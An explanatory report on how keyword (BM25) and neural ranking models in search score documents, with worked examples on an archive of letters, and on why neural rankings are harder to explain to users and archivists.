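# Neural ranking models in search: why their results are hard to explain to users and archivists, and what can be done

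## How does a keyword search engine rank documents, and what counts as explaining a ranking?

A search engine takes a short request in words and returns documents from a collection, usually listed with the best matches first. A ranking model gives each document a number, called the relevance score, and the system sorts the documents by that number. For several decades, most ranking models worked by counting the words that a request and a document had in common. Many search systems now also use neural ranking models, which are neural networks that learn from examples of relevant documents and compare texts by meaning. These models find documents that word counting misses, but searchers and curators can rarely learn why one document came first and another never appeared. A curator here is the archivist or librarian responsible for the collection and for how people find things in it.

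This report covers keyword ranking first because many archives and libraries still depend on it, and because it gives an idea of what a complete explanation of a ranking would look like.

### From a query to a list

A query is the words a person types into a search engine. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, describe it as a representation, "not necessarily very good or very complete", of what the person wants to know. A document is relevant if the person searching judges that it meets that underlying need, so it can be relevant without containing any of the query's words.

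The engine looks up the words of a query in an index made in advance, rather than reading through the collection each time. The index works much like the index of a book. For every word in the collection, it lists the documents that contain the word and how many times it appears in each.

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 letters, and a historian interested in dock workers' disputes searches for "harbour strike". The word "harbour" occurs in 400 letters and "strike" in 150. Letter A contains "harbour" three times and "strike" once. Letter B contains "strike" twice but not "harbour". Letter C reports that "dockers downed tools at the port", which is exactly what the historian is looking for, but it contains neither search word.

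The older kind of search is Boolean. The user writes a condition with the operators AND, OR and NOT, and the engine returns the set of documents that meet it. The query "harbour AND strike" returns A but not B, "harbour OR strike" returns both, and neither query returns C. Anyone can check these results by looking for the words, which is a large part of the appeal. Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *The extended Boolean model versus ranked retrieval* reports that many professionals prefer Boolean search for its control and transparency, and that in 2007 most law librarians still seemed to recommend it for thorough searches. However, the chapter also cites a 1994 experiment by Turtle on part of the legal database Westlaw, in which plain typed queries beat Boolean queries written by Westlaw's own reference librarians for most of the information needs he tested. AND tends to exclude too many documents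 and OR to include too many, and it is hard to write a query that falls between the two.

A ranked search orders documents by estimated relevance. In his 2008 blog post *set retrieval vs ranked retrieval*, on The Noisy Channel, the search specialist Daniel Tunkelang pointed out that a ranking has no clear line between relevant and irrelevant documents, so even the number of results doesn't mean much. Most large engines first select a set of documents and then rank it. The selection rule can matter as much as the ranking. AtoM, a program that archives use to publish their descriptions, joins search words with AND by default, so the historian's two-word search would exclude letter B before any ranking took place.

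### BM25

The standard formula for keyword ranking is BM25 (the letters stand for "best matching"). It is the default in the widely used search software Elasticsearch, as the documentation from Elastic records, and a draft of FOLIO's *Basic search index documentation* gives it as the method of relevance sorting in FOLIO, a library platform. In a common version, the score of a document is the sum, over the words of the query, of

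IDF × tf × (k1 + 1) / (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × dl / avdl))

where

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here tf, the term frequency, is the number of times the word occurs in the document, dl is the document's length, and avdl is the average document length in the collection. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The values k1 and b are settings.

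IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight than common ones. In the historian's collection, it is 3.22 for "harbour" and 4.20 for "strike". The formula includes the "1 +" because an older version turns negative for any word in more than half the documents, as Stanford NLP's textbook page *Okapi BM25* notes.

The setting k1 controls saturation, the effect by which each further occurrence of a word adds less to the score. With k1 = 1.2 and a letter of average length, one occurrence counts as 1, two as 1.375, three as 1.57 and ten as 1.96, and the total never exceeds 2.2. Robertson and Zaragoza derive this shape from the idea that a word's occurrences are evidence of whether the document is about what the word denotes, which even a hundred occurrences can at most confirm. Setting k1 to zero makes the formula ignore repetition, and a very high value brings it close to raw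 counting.

The setting b controls how much the score is corrected for length. When a letter is long because its writer was wordy, extra occurrences of a word mean little and the count should shrink in proportion, but when it is long because it covers more topics, the count should stay as it is. Real collections contain both kinds of letter, so b can range from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction), and 0.75 is a usual choice. At that setting, if letter A were twice the average length, its score would drop by almost a quarter.

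With all three letters at average length, the scores are as follows.

| Letter | From "harbour" | From "strike" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.22 × 1.57 = 5.06 | 4.20 × 1 = 4.20 | 9.25 |
| B | 0 | 4.20 × 1.375 = 5.77 | 5.77 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each score is exactly the sum of the words' contributions, so the table is a complete explanation of the ranking. The discrepancy of 0.01 in A's row comes from rounding.

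That split follows from how Robertson and Zaragoza build the formula. They start by aiming to order documents by their probability of being relevant. They then assume that words occur independently of each other among relevant documents, and likewise among irrelevant ones, so the evidence becomes a product with one factor per word. They also assume that words outside the query are no evidence either way. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and they drop whatever is the same for every document because it cannot change the order. The resulting score of 9.25 is therefore not a probability, and we can't tell from it alone how good letter A is.

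Letter C is missed because of the assumption about words outside the query. The engine ignores "dockers" and "port" because the historian did not type them. It never scores C at all, since it only looks at letters in the index lists for "harbour" and "strike". Those lists hold at most 550 different letters, so at least 9,450 are never considered. Query expansion is a partial remedy. The user marks a few results as relevant, and the system adds informative words from them to the query. If letter A mentioned dockers, the expanded query might find C. A variant treats the top few results as relevant without asking the user. Robertson and Zaragoza report that this variant improves results on average but tends to fail on queries that were difficult to begin with.

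The *Explain API* in OpenSearch, an open-source search program, returns every component of the BM25 score for a chosen document and query. OpenSearch's version of BM25 leaves out the factor (k1 + 1), which is the same for every word, so letter A would score about 4.21 and letter B about 2.62, and their order would not change. The function is meant for developers, and the documentation advises using it sparingly because it is slow and uses a lot of computing resources.

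Robertson and Zaragoza concede that the theory gives no guidance on how to set k1 and b, so the arithmetic cannot justify the values chosen. Experiments favour values of k1 between 1.2 and 2 and of b between 0.5 and 0.8, but the best choice varies with the documents and the queries. Few archives are likely to have run such experiments on their own holdings. After AtoM moved to Elasticsearch, a reply in the user forum thread *Order of search hits in a long list of returns* explained that the team had kept most of the default settings because it had not yet had the chance to experiment with them.

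### Learning to rank, and measuring a ranking

Large search services wanted to use evidence of relevance beyond a document's text. In learning to rank, engineers describe each pair of query and document by a list of hand-made features, such as the document's BM25 score, its length, how many other pages link to it, and how often people clicked on it. An algorithm then learns from judged examples how to combine the features into one score. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* that the method is still widely used but does not overcome the mismatch between a searcher's words and a document's. Each feature still has a name that a person can understand, but the combination may be harder to understand because a popular type of model adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The score also no longer splits neatly into a contribution from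 each word.

Researchers often compare ranking models using nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure of ranking quality. Assessors grade documents for relevance, say from 0 to 3. Each document's grade is divided by log2(position + 1), so that a good document counts for less further down the list. The nDCG is the sum of these values divided by the sum for the best possible order. If letter A deserves a 3, C a 2 and B a 1, the list "A, B" scores 3.63 out of a possible 4.76, an nDCG of 0.76. If no assessor had read letter C, the best possible order would be "A, B" and the same list would have an nDCG of 1. In a large archive, where nobody can grade everything, a high nDCG is therefore weak evidence that nothing important is missing from the list.

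### What a person may be asking

"Why did I get these results?" can mean several things. *EXS* (Singh, 2018), an early search system with built-in explanations, was designed to answer three questions: why a document is relevant to the query, why it ranks above another one, and how the ranker interprets the query. Surveys such as *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) use a similar division. A pointwise explanation accounts for one document's score, a pairwise explanation for the order of two documents, and a listwise explanation for the whole list of top results.

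For BM25, readers can answer all of these questions from the table of letters. Letter A scores 9.25 because it gets 5.06 from "harbour" and 4.20 from "strike". It beats B by 3.48 because its 5.06 from "harbour", a word B lacks, outweighs B's advantage of 1.57 on "strike". No letter without "harbour" could overtake A, however often it repeated "strike", because saturation caps the contribution of "strike" at 9.23.

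The order of results can depend on rules outside the scoring formula. ArcLight, another program for searching archival descriptions, can group results by collection. Participants in the forum thread *Seeking ArcLight Search Relevance Explanation* had to work out that it then ranks each collection by its single highest-scoring document. A collection with little other relevant material can therefore rank high because of one letter, and an explanation of that letter's score would not show readers why the collection ranks where it does.

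Users may also want to know why a document is missing from the list. Chandna and Sen (2024), in *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, observe that research has paid this case little attention, and they look for words that would raise a document's rank if added to it. Adding "strike" once to letter C would bring it into the list in third place, and adding "harbour" and "strike" once each would put it above B. A curator can act on this, for instance by adding the missing terms to the catalogue description, provided the engine searches descriptions too. The historian is worse off, because they would have to know that C exists to ask why it is absent.

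### Transparent, interpretable, faithful, plausible

People use these words loosely, and Saha and colleagues treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. It helps to keep four ideas apart.

A system is transparent if its operators disclose its rules and data. It is interpretable if a person can trace a particular result to its causes. A system can be transparent without being interpretable. In *transparency in information retrieval* (The Noisy Channel, 2008), Tunkelang complained that the standard ranking formulas are fully public but remain opaque to the people who use them. He called what users lack "transparency", but in the terms used here it is interpretability. BM25 is interpretable for someone who has the index counts and ten minutes to work through them, but not for a reader who sees only a list of titles.

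Faithfulness and plausibility are properties of an explanation. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computed. In *Explainable Information Retrieval*, Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) describe a test for a similar property, which they call fidelity. The test is to derive a second prediction from the explanation and check whether it agrees with the model's. The table passes this test easily. It implies that letter A would score about 4.20 without the word "harbour", and the model would give it the same score.

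An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people or seems useful to them, whether or not it is faithful. A note beside letter A saying "describes labour unrest at the docks" would satisfy most historians. The note might be true, but BM25 did not compute what the letter describes. A letter about lightning striking the harbour wall would also score 9.25 if its word counts and length were the same. Help pages can also contain errors. Biodiversity Heritage Library's *How are search results ranked?* correctly tells readers that rare terms such as "hippopotamus" carry more weight, but the same sentence gives a very long field as part of the reason for a higher rank. In formulas like BM25, a long field normally lowers the score.

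## How do neural ranking models decide what is relevant?

Neural ranking models can find letter C, which BM25 missed, because they turn texts into numbers that reflect meaning and compare those numbers. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations with adjustable values called parameters. Nobody writes the rules for the comparison, because training changes the parameters little by little until the output fits a large set of examples.

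Neural ranking models differ mainly in when they compare the query with the document. *A Deep Relevance Matching Model for Ad-hoc Retrieval* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between models that condense each text separately before comparing them and models that compare the words of the two texts from the start. Condensing texts separately lets a search service process its whole collection in advance. Comparing the words directly tends to be more accurate, but it can't begin until someone types a query.

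### Early matching networks

DRMM, which Guo and colleagues proposed, compares words from the start. It uses word embeddings, which are vectors learned from large amounts of text so that words appearing in similar contexts get similar vectors. The similarity of two words ranges from −1 to 1, and a word has a similarity of 1 to itself.

For each query word, DRMM computes the similarity to every word in the document and counts how many results fall into each of several ranges. In the paper's example, the query word is "car" and the document consists of the words "car", "rent", "truck", "bump", "injunction" and "runway". Their similarities to "car" are 1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, which gives these counts:

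| −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

This histogram has the same number of columns however long the document is. Exact matches have their own column because Guo and colleagues still consider them the most important signal in search. A network with 155 parameters turns the histogram into a score for the query word. DRMM then weights each query word's score, with IDF weights working best, and adds up the results. The total is therefore a sum of one contribution per query word, as in BM25.

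DRMM learns from pairs of documents, one more relevant to a query than the other. The penalty for each pair is max(0, 1 − s⁺ + s⁻), where s⁺ is the score of the more relevant document and s⁻ the score of the other. The penalty is zero once the more relevant document scores at least 1 higher, so training only rewards scoring the documents in the right order.

DRMM would give letter C some credit, since "port" should be quite similar to "harbour". But each word has a single vector whatever its context, so the letter about lightning striking the harbour wall (letter D) would still get full credit for "strike".

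The best version of DRMM did only slightly better than BM25. Its nDCG for the top 20 results was 0.431 against BM25's 0.418 on a collection of news articles, and 0.258 against 0.225 on web pages. The other neural models in the same experiments all did worse than BM25, and some scored less than half as high.

### Cross-encoders

BERT, a language model released in 2018, takes a word's context into account. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a vector. In each of its layers, a mechanism called attention replaces every token's vector with a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, using weights computed from their vectors. After several layers, "strike" in a sentence about wages has a different vector from "strike" in a sentence about lightning. BERT had already been trained on a large body of general text, so it needed relatively few examples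 to learn a new task.

Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, turned BERT into a cross-encoder. They joined the query and a passage into a single input of at most 512 tokens. Attention runs across both texts, so the vector for "harbour" in the query can take in information from "port" in the passage. A small extra network takes the final vector of a marker at the start of the input and computes the probability that the passage is relevant. The system repeats this for each of the 1,000 passages that BM25 ranks highest and sorts them by probability.

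The training examples came from MS MARCO, a dataset with about a million queries from Bing users, along with passages that people marked as relevant. The irrelevant examples, known as negatives, are other passages that BM25 had ranked highly for the same query. If the model gives a passage a probability p of being relevant, the penalty is −ln(p) when the passage is marked relevant and −ln(1 − p) when it is not. For a relevant passage, the penalty is 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gives it 0.1.

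These labels are incomplete. Each query has one marked passage on average, and the annotators saw only Bing's top ten results. A relevant passage that no annotator saw can therefore be treated as irrelevant in training. The model learns to predict which passage an annotator would have marked for a web user's question, and a historian may judge the relevance of a letter quite differently.

The cross-encoder's results were still much better than DRMM's. One measure of ranking takes 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if there is none in the top ten, and averages this over all queries. By this measure, BM25 scored 0.167 on MS MARCO and the cross-encoder scored 0.365. Training the cross-encoder on 100,000 pairs, less than 0.3% of the data, was enough to beat the best earlier system.

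But a cross-encoder would be slow to rank the historian's 10,000 letters, because it would have to process every one of them again for each new query. Long letters would also exceed the limit of 512 tokens. Xu and colleagues describe a common solution to this, which is to cut a long document into passages, score each one and combine the scores.

### Dual encoders

A dual encoder does most of its computation before anyone searches. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes one that uses two BERT networks. The first turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, which the system stores. When a query arrives, the second turns it into a vector of the same length. The relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors, which the system calculates by multiplying each number in one by the number in the same position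 in the other and adding up the results.

This example for "harbour strike" uses invented values and three numbers per text instead of 768. The first is high for texts about ports, the second for labour disputes and the third for weather. In a real model, nobody assigns meanings to the numbers.

| Text | Vector | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | |
| Letter A | (0.7, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.49 + 0.42 + 0.01 = 0.92 |
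| Letter B | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.07 + 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.64 |
| Letter C | (0.6, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.01 = 0.85 |
| Letter D | (0.6, 0.0, 0.8) | 0.42 + 0.00 + 0.08 = 0.50 |

Letter C ranks second although it shares no word with the query, and the letter about lightning drops to last. This is the best possible order, given grades of 3 for A, 2 for C and 1 for B.

The vectors have to be good for this to work, and that depends on training. Each example consists of a question q, a passage p⁺ that answers it and some passages p⁻ that don't. The model's task is to increase the fraction

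exp(q·p⁺) / (exp(q·p⁺) + Σ exp(q·p⁻))

where q·p is the dot product. If C were the right answer in the table and B and D were the negatives, the fraction would be 0.40. Training would adjust both networks to move C's vector closer to the query's and the other two further away. After enough examples, the model can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* with a passage that calls Sauron a "villain", which is the example that Karpukhin and colleagues give.

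The choice of negatives strongly affects the results. Karpukhin and colleagues processed 128 questions at a time and used the answers to the other 127 as negatives for each question. The top five results then contained the answer for 55.8% of questions. When they added one harder negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer, the figure rose to 65.8%. Letter D would be a negative of this kind. Labels can also come from a model instead of people. *RocketQA* (2020) used a cross-encoder to label additional passages and trained a dual encoder on those labels.

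To find the highest dot products quickly, the system uses nearest-neighbour search, which organises the vectors so that it checks only a small part of them. Karpukhin and colleagues' system could handle 995 questions per second over 21 million passages. Computing the vectors took about nine hours on eight graphics processors and indexing them took another 8.5 hours, whereas building a keyword index took half an hour.

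Unlike a keyword engine, a dual encoder can score any letter against any query, so when a letter is missing from the results, it usually ranked below the cut-off, for instance outside the top 100.

Representing a passage as a single vector loses detail. Karpukhin and colleagues found that BM25 is more sensitive than their single-vector model to highly selective keywords and phrases, which in an archive could be a surname or the name of a ship. BM25 also did better on one of their five datasets, SQuAD, where it returned the answer in the top 20 passages for 68.8% of questions, compared with 63.2% for their model. The people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words. Two later designs keep more detail. ColBERT stores a vector for every token, and SPLADE stores a weight for individual words.

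### Large language models

Large language models are trained to continue text, but they can also rank documents without being trained to do so. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) describes the main ways to prompt them for this. A pointwise method shows the model one document, asks whether it is relevant, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. A pairwise method asks which of two documents is more relevant, and a setwise method asks for the best document in a small set. A listwise method shows the model several labelled documents and asks it to write the labels in order of relevance. RankGPT, a well-known listwise method, handles long lists by moving a window of, say, 20 documents up the list ten places at a time.

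Writing out a ranking is slow, and the output can be unusable. *HeadRank* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) produced a correctly formatted ranking for only 76.6% of queries, compared with 95.8% for a model with four billion parameters.

In September 2026, the company TypeSafe AI introduced what are now called decision models, which give a probability for each possible answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question instead of generating text. By mid-November, the model marketplace OpenRouter listed 35 of them. Gruber tested 19 decision models as rankers on 35 test sets. The best one tied with the two best commercial rerankers and cost $1.27 per 1,000 queries, compared with $2.84 and $5.05 for those two.

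Gruber also found two problems that would matter to a curator. First, when a model answers one multiple-choice question about all the candidates, a document's score can depend on the order in which they arrive. A separate yes/no question for each document avoids this, because each score is independent of the other documents. When Gruber shuffled the candidates in a test set of scientific claims, the nDCG of one model, Drex Max v1.1, fell from 0.525 to 0.180, while that of Google's Gemini Decision 1 hardly changed. Second, Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of the queries to Gemini Decision 1 because of words in the candidate documents, even though the documents came from harmless public test sets. An archive of court records or war correspondence could easily trigger such a filter more often.

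Another approach, described by Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, takes the score from the model's attention weights. A large language model has many attention heads, which calculate attention separately and in parallel. The model receives all the candidate documents followed by the query. For each head, the system adds up the attention weights from the query's tokens to a document's tokens and divides the total by the number of query tokens. If "harbour" and "strike" were one token each and gave letter C total weights of 0.03 and 0.05, its score for that head would be 0.04. The system then adds up each document's scores from the different heads.

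Not all attention heads are useful for ranking. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them, and Tian and colleagues trained a small additional network to choose a few for each query. On 11 test sets, the chosen heads gave an average nDCG of 0.505, against 0.485 with all heads and 0.463 when the same model wrote out its ranking. A small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO scored 0.480, so a much larger model does not always rank better. Wang and colleagues point out that documents in the middle of a long list receive almost identical attention scores. They reduced this problem by training the selected heads on pairs of documents with adjacent relevance grades, using only 211 queries.

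Many of these rankers now learn from other models. In *DecisionRank*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter language model rank the candidates for 16,000 queries, then trained smaller models to reproduce its preferences. The training penalises a small model whenever its scores order two candidates differently from the large model, and also gives it feedback on the rankings it currently produces. Even the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, slightly outperformed the large one on web questions. Because these small models learn what counts as relevant largely from another neural network's preferences, their rankings are harder to trace back to any human judgement.

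### How the parts work together

Most systems combine a fast method with an accurate one. First-stage retrieval uses BM25, a dual encoder or both to select perhaps 100 candidates from the whole collection. A reranker, such as a cross-encoder or a language model, then puts the candidates in their final order.

BM25 scores and dot products are on different scales, so adding them directly makes little sense. A common solution is reciprocal rank fusion, which *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) uses to merge BM25 and vector rankings. It usually scores a document by adding 1 / (60 + rank) for each list the document appears in. The merged scores below assume that the collection holds only these four letters and that BM25, which gives A and D the same score, lists A first.

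| Letter | Rank by BM25 | Rank by dual encoder | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.0328 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 0.0318 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.0317 |
| C | none | 2 | 0.0161 |

Letter C comes last because only one of the two methods found it. In the full collection, every letter in the top 63 of both lists would rank above it. C would probably still be among the 100 candidates, so a good reranker could move it to second place, but no reranker could recover it if the first stage had dropped it.

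The evidence on whether merging helps is mixed. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) tested search in specialist Greek texts. In subject areas the dual encoder had not been trained on, the merged list had an nDCG of 0.672, against 0.644 for BM25, the better single method there. In familiar areas the gain was smaller, from 0.667 for the dual encoder to 0.680. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) also found consistent but modest gains with all five dual encoders it combined with BM25. But *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a search system for research groups, found no measurable gain over the better method on either of two collections of scientific literature.

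Ideally, a system would choose the right method for each query. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that this is difficult, at least in searches of program code. BM25 beat the dual encoder on about a quarter of the queries, but neither trained classifiers nor language models could predict which ones.

Rerankers can also make a list worse. Gruber tested 31 of them on German documents of about 8,400 tokens. All 31 ranked the documents worse than a good first stage had when they received only the first 1,024 tokens of each document. With the first 8,192 tokens, 23 significantly improved on a first stage that used embeddings. An archive with long reports or minute books should therefore find out how much of each document its reranker processes.

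### How much better than BM25?

The table gives recent results as nDCG for the top ten documents. TREC DL consists of web questions. BEIR is a group of test sets from different fields, and Wu and colleagues used seven of them. BRIGHT contains queries whose relevant documents are hard to find by either wording or general similarity. The BRIGHT figures come from a comparison in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026).

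| Test | BM25 | Neural model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL | 0.393 | 0.643 (BM25, then reranker) | Wu and colleagues |
| BEIR, seven sets | 0.437 | 0.580 (BM25, then reranker) | Wu and colleagues |
| BRIGHT | 0.145 | 0.244 to 0.289 (dual encoders trained for such queries) | *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* |
| Scientific papers (LitSearch) | 0.378 | 0.485 (dual encoder) | *MuninAI* |
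| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 0.652 | 0.479 (dual encoder) | *MuninAI* |
| Greek, familiar subjects | 0.585 | 0.667 (dual encoder) | *Teaching Nemotron Greek* |
| Greek, unfamiliar subjects | 0.644 | 0.564 to 0.575 (dual encoders) | *Teaching Nemotron Greek* |

Reranking produces the largest gains, and they are substantial. Dual encoders are less dependable, and their performance seems to depend heavily on whether their training resembled the collection. On BRIGHT, the general-purpose dual encoders in *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026) score only 0.114 to 0.165, roughly the level of BM25. Rerankers can have this problem too. Wu and colleagues started from a first stage that already scored 0.306 on BRIGHT. Several established rerankers lowered that score, one of them to 0.223, while the best model Wu and colleagues built raised it to 0.369.

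The advantage of neural models over BM25 also depends on how similar the documents are to each other. *RARE* (2026) measured how much of the required information appeared in the top ten results. On general Wikipedia text, a commercial embedding model from OpenAI found 93% of it, while BM25 found 65%. In legal, financial and patent documents, which repeat each other much more, the advantage shrank to between 6 and 12 percentage points.

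None of these test sets resembles an archive's letters or catalogue descriptions. Routine correspondence from a single office may be closer to the repetitive legal and financial documents than to Wikipedia, and older spelling or specialist vocabulary could make it unlike the model's training data. I expect reranking to help in many archives, but there is no good basis for predicting how much.

### What search agents use

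More and more searches come from agents, which are language models that write their own queries, look at the results and search again until they can answer a question. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of these agents with 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. In that paper, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25 and 70.1% with a dual encoder, so embeddings seemed clearly better.

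Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, largely closed this gap. They let the agent browse up to 1,000 results per query instead of five, and they tuned BM25 for long documents by setting b to 1 and k1 to 25, far above its usual values. This makes saturation much weaker, so ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length count 7.4 times as much as one, instead of about twice as much. With these changes, GPT-5 reached 74.6% with BM25, slightly more than the 73.0% that the earlier run with embeddings scored under the same grading. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%. Because several things changed at once, these results are not a clean comparison of BM25 with embeddings, but they show that the earlier BM25 result was far below what the method can do.

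*SAGE* (2026) suggests another reason for the original gap. The dual encoder in BrowseComp-Plus processed only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, which often contained the answer, while BM25 searched the full text and picked up more irrelevant matches. In *SAGE*'s own tests, where documents were longer and evidence was more scattered, BM25 consistently beat dual encoders built on language models.

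Some agents search without a ranking model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave an agent command-line tools such as grep, which finds every line containing a given string. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model in both cases, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 80.0% with these tools and 69.0% with a dual encoder, and the tools cut the cost by 29%. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, also found that grep generally beat vector search on 116 questions about past conversations, though the scores depended heavily on the software around the model. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, which tested code search, replacing the search tool changed an agent's score by about 0.04 at most, while scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across language models.

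Embeddings are still useful alongside exact search. *GrepSeek* (2026), which trains agents to search with grep, acknowledges that vector search can work better when documents use different words for the same thing. The agents in *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) use embeddings to narrow the collection and then run exact searches on what remains.

An agent looking for the historian's dispute might try "dockers", "port" and "walkout" without being told to, and would then find letter C by plain word matching. The language model now makes the step from "harbour" to "port" before it searches. A log of the agent's searches would show exactly which words led to the letter, but not why the model chose them or which others it never tried.

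## Why is a neural ranking harder to explain than a keyword ranking?

A three-row table fully explained how BM25 ranked letters A, B and C. Nobody can draw up such a table for a cross-encoder or a dual encoder, even with full access to the model's parameters. This has several largely separate causes, so a method that addresses one may not help with the others.

### The score no longer splits by word

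In BM25, "harbour" adds 5.06 to letter A's score whether or not "strike" also occurs there. In a cross-encoder, attention mixes information from all the words, so the effect of one word depends on the others. Suppose a cross-encoder gives letter C, in which dockers down tools at the port, a probability of 0.80 of being relevant to "harbour strike". A curator then deletes words from the letter and runs the model again, with these invented results:

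| Text of letter C | Probability |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.80 |
| Without "dockers" | 0.70 |
| Without "port" | 0.72 |
| Without either | 0.15 |

Either "port" or "dockers" is enough to place the dispute at the docks, so deleting just one makes little difference. "Dockers" contributes 0.10 if "port" is still in the letter and 0.57 if it isn't. Both figures are correct, so anyone who wants a single number needs a rule for choosing between them or averaging them.

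Some neural models are easier to explain than others. DRMM, like a keyword ranking, adds up one contribution per query word, although a small neural network computes each contribution.

A full record of the calculation would be exact, but it wouldn't help much. The smaller version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, and no archivist could get from a printout of every multiplication to a statement about dockers.

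### Numbers without names

A dual encoder's score is a sum of products, one for each position in the two vectors, but the positions don't stand for anything a person can name. The meanings used in the earlier example (ports, labour disputes and weather) were invented for the example.

To see how little the model depends on such meanings, take the first two numbers in every vector, x and y, and replace them with (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2. This rotates all the vectors together and leaves every dot product as it was. The parts of each score change completely:

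| Letter | Parts before | Parts after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 + 0.42 + 0.01 | 0.91 + 0 + 0.01 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.07 + 0.56 + 0.01 | 0.63 + 0 + 0.01 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.01 | 0.84 + 0 + 0.01 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.42 + 0 + 0.08 | 0.42 + 0 + 0.08 | 0.50 |

Before the rotation, the parts of the score showed that letter B matched the query on labour disputes and letter D matched it on ports. Afterwards, both letters get most of their score from the same mixture of the two topics. The ranking and the training penalty stay the same because the formula that Karpukhin and colleagues used depends only on dot products, so it doesn't favour the readable version. A real vector has 768 positions, which allows countless unreadable versions.

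### No edge to the results

BM25 leaves out letter C because it contains neither "harbour" nor "strike", which is easy to explain. A dual encoder doesn't require matching words. It can score all 10,000 letters, including one about the price of butter, which might get 0.31, so the system cuts the list at a fixed length or a minimum score.

If the result list is limited to 100 letters, the letter ranked 101st is missing because 100 others scored higher, perhaps by 0.001. If the archive then adds ten letters about another dock strike, a letter ranked 95th could drop out even though its text and score have not changed. To explain its absence, the archivist would have to explain the scores of the letters above it.

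A minimum score has no better basis. The training formula rewards a model for scoring the right passage above the wrong ones, and only the differences between scores matter. In the earlier example, with C as the right answer and B and D as negatives, the fraction to increase was 0.40. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves it at 0.40. Training therefore doesn't set a score at which relevance begins, and a threshold that works for "harbour strike" may be much too strict for another query. A cross-encoder's probabilities have an obvious dividing line at 0.5, but they reflect the gaps in the training labels and exist only for documents that reached the reranker.

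Nearest-neighbour search checks only some of the vectors, so it can occasionally miss a letter that would have scored well. The letter is then missing because of how the software organised the vectors, and even a perfect explanation of the ranking model would not reveal this.

### Whose idea of relevance?

BM25, a keyword ranking method, scores relevance with a one-line formula that has two settings. A neural model learns what counts as relevant from examples that the searcher almost never sees. A model trained on web questions has mostly learned to favour passages that answer a question directly. If a historian searched for "harbour strike", it could rank a letter that sums up the dispute in one neat sentence above a docker's long first-hand account, which the historian might value far more. The results page would not show that the model had learned to rank from web users' questions.

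In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, the Google engineer Pandu Nayak confirmed that the company trains its three main deep learning models for ranking (RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed BERT) partly on users' queries and clicks (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Google also adjusts RankBrain and RankEmbed BERT using scores from human raters, whom it asks to put themselves in the place of a typical user. Nayak accepted that an expert might find the resulting choices less useful. Google wrote in one of its own slides that raters have a few minutes to grasp a topic that users may have years of experience with.

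Nayak added that, overall, people search more when the ratings improve. That is a good reason for a web search company to rely on raters, but experts probably make up a much larger share of an archive's users.

### Stages and versions

The same question about letter C can have a different answer at each stage. BM25 never scored it, the dual encoder ranked it second, and the merged list put it last. In the full collection, a cut at 100 candidates might have removed it, or a reranker that processes only the start of a long letter might have missed the sentence about the dockers. A tool that explains the reranker's scores can do so only for documents the reranker received.

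Google's system has the same structure on a much larger scale. According to Nayak's testimony, it retrieves tens of thousands of pages for a query, mainly through an index of words, and uses a large set of signals to reduce them to several hundred. A signal is a number that describes a page or its match with the query. Deep learning models then adjust the scores, and RankBrain, which takes a lot of computation, handles only the top 20 or 30 pages. Nayak agreed that these models can't score a page that the earlier stages didn't retrieve.

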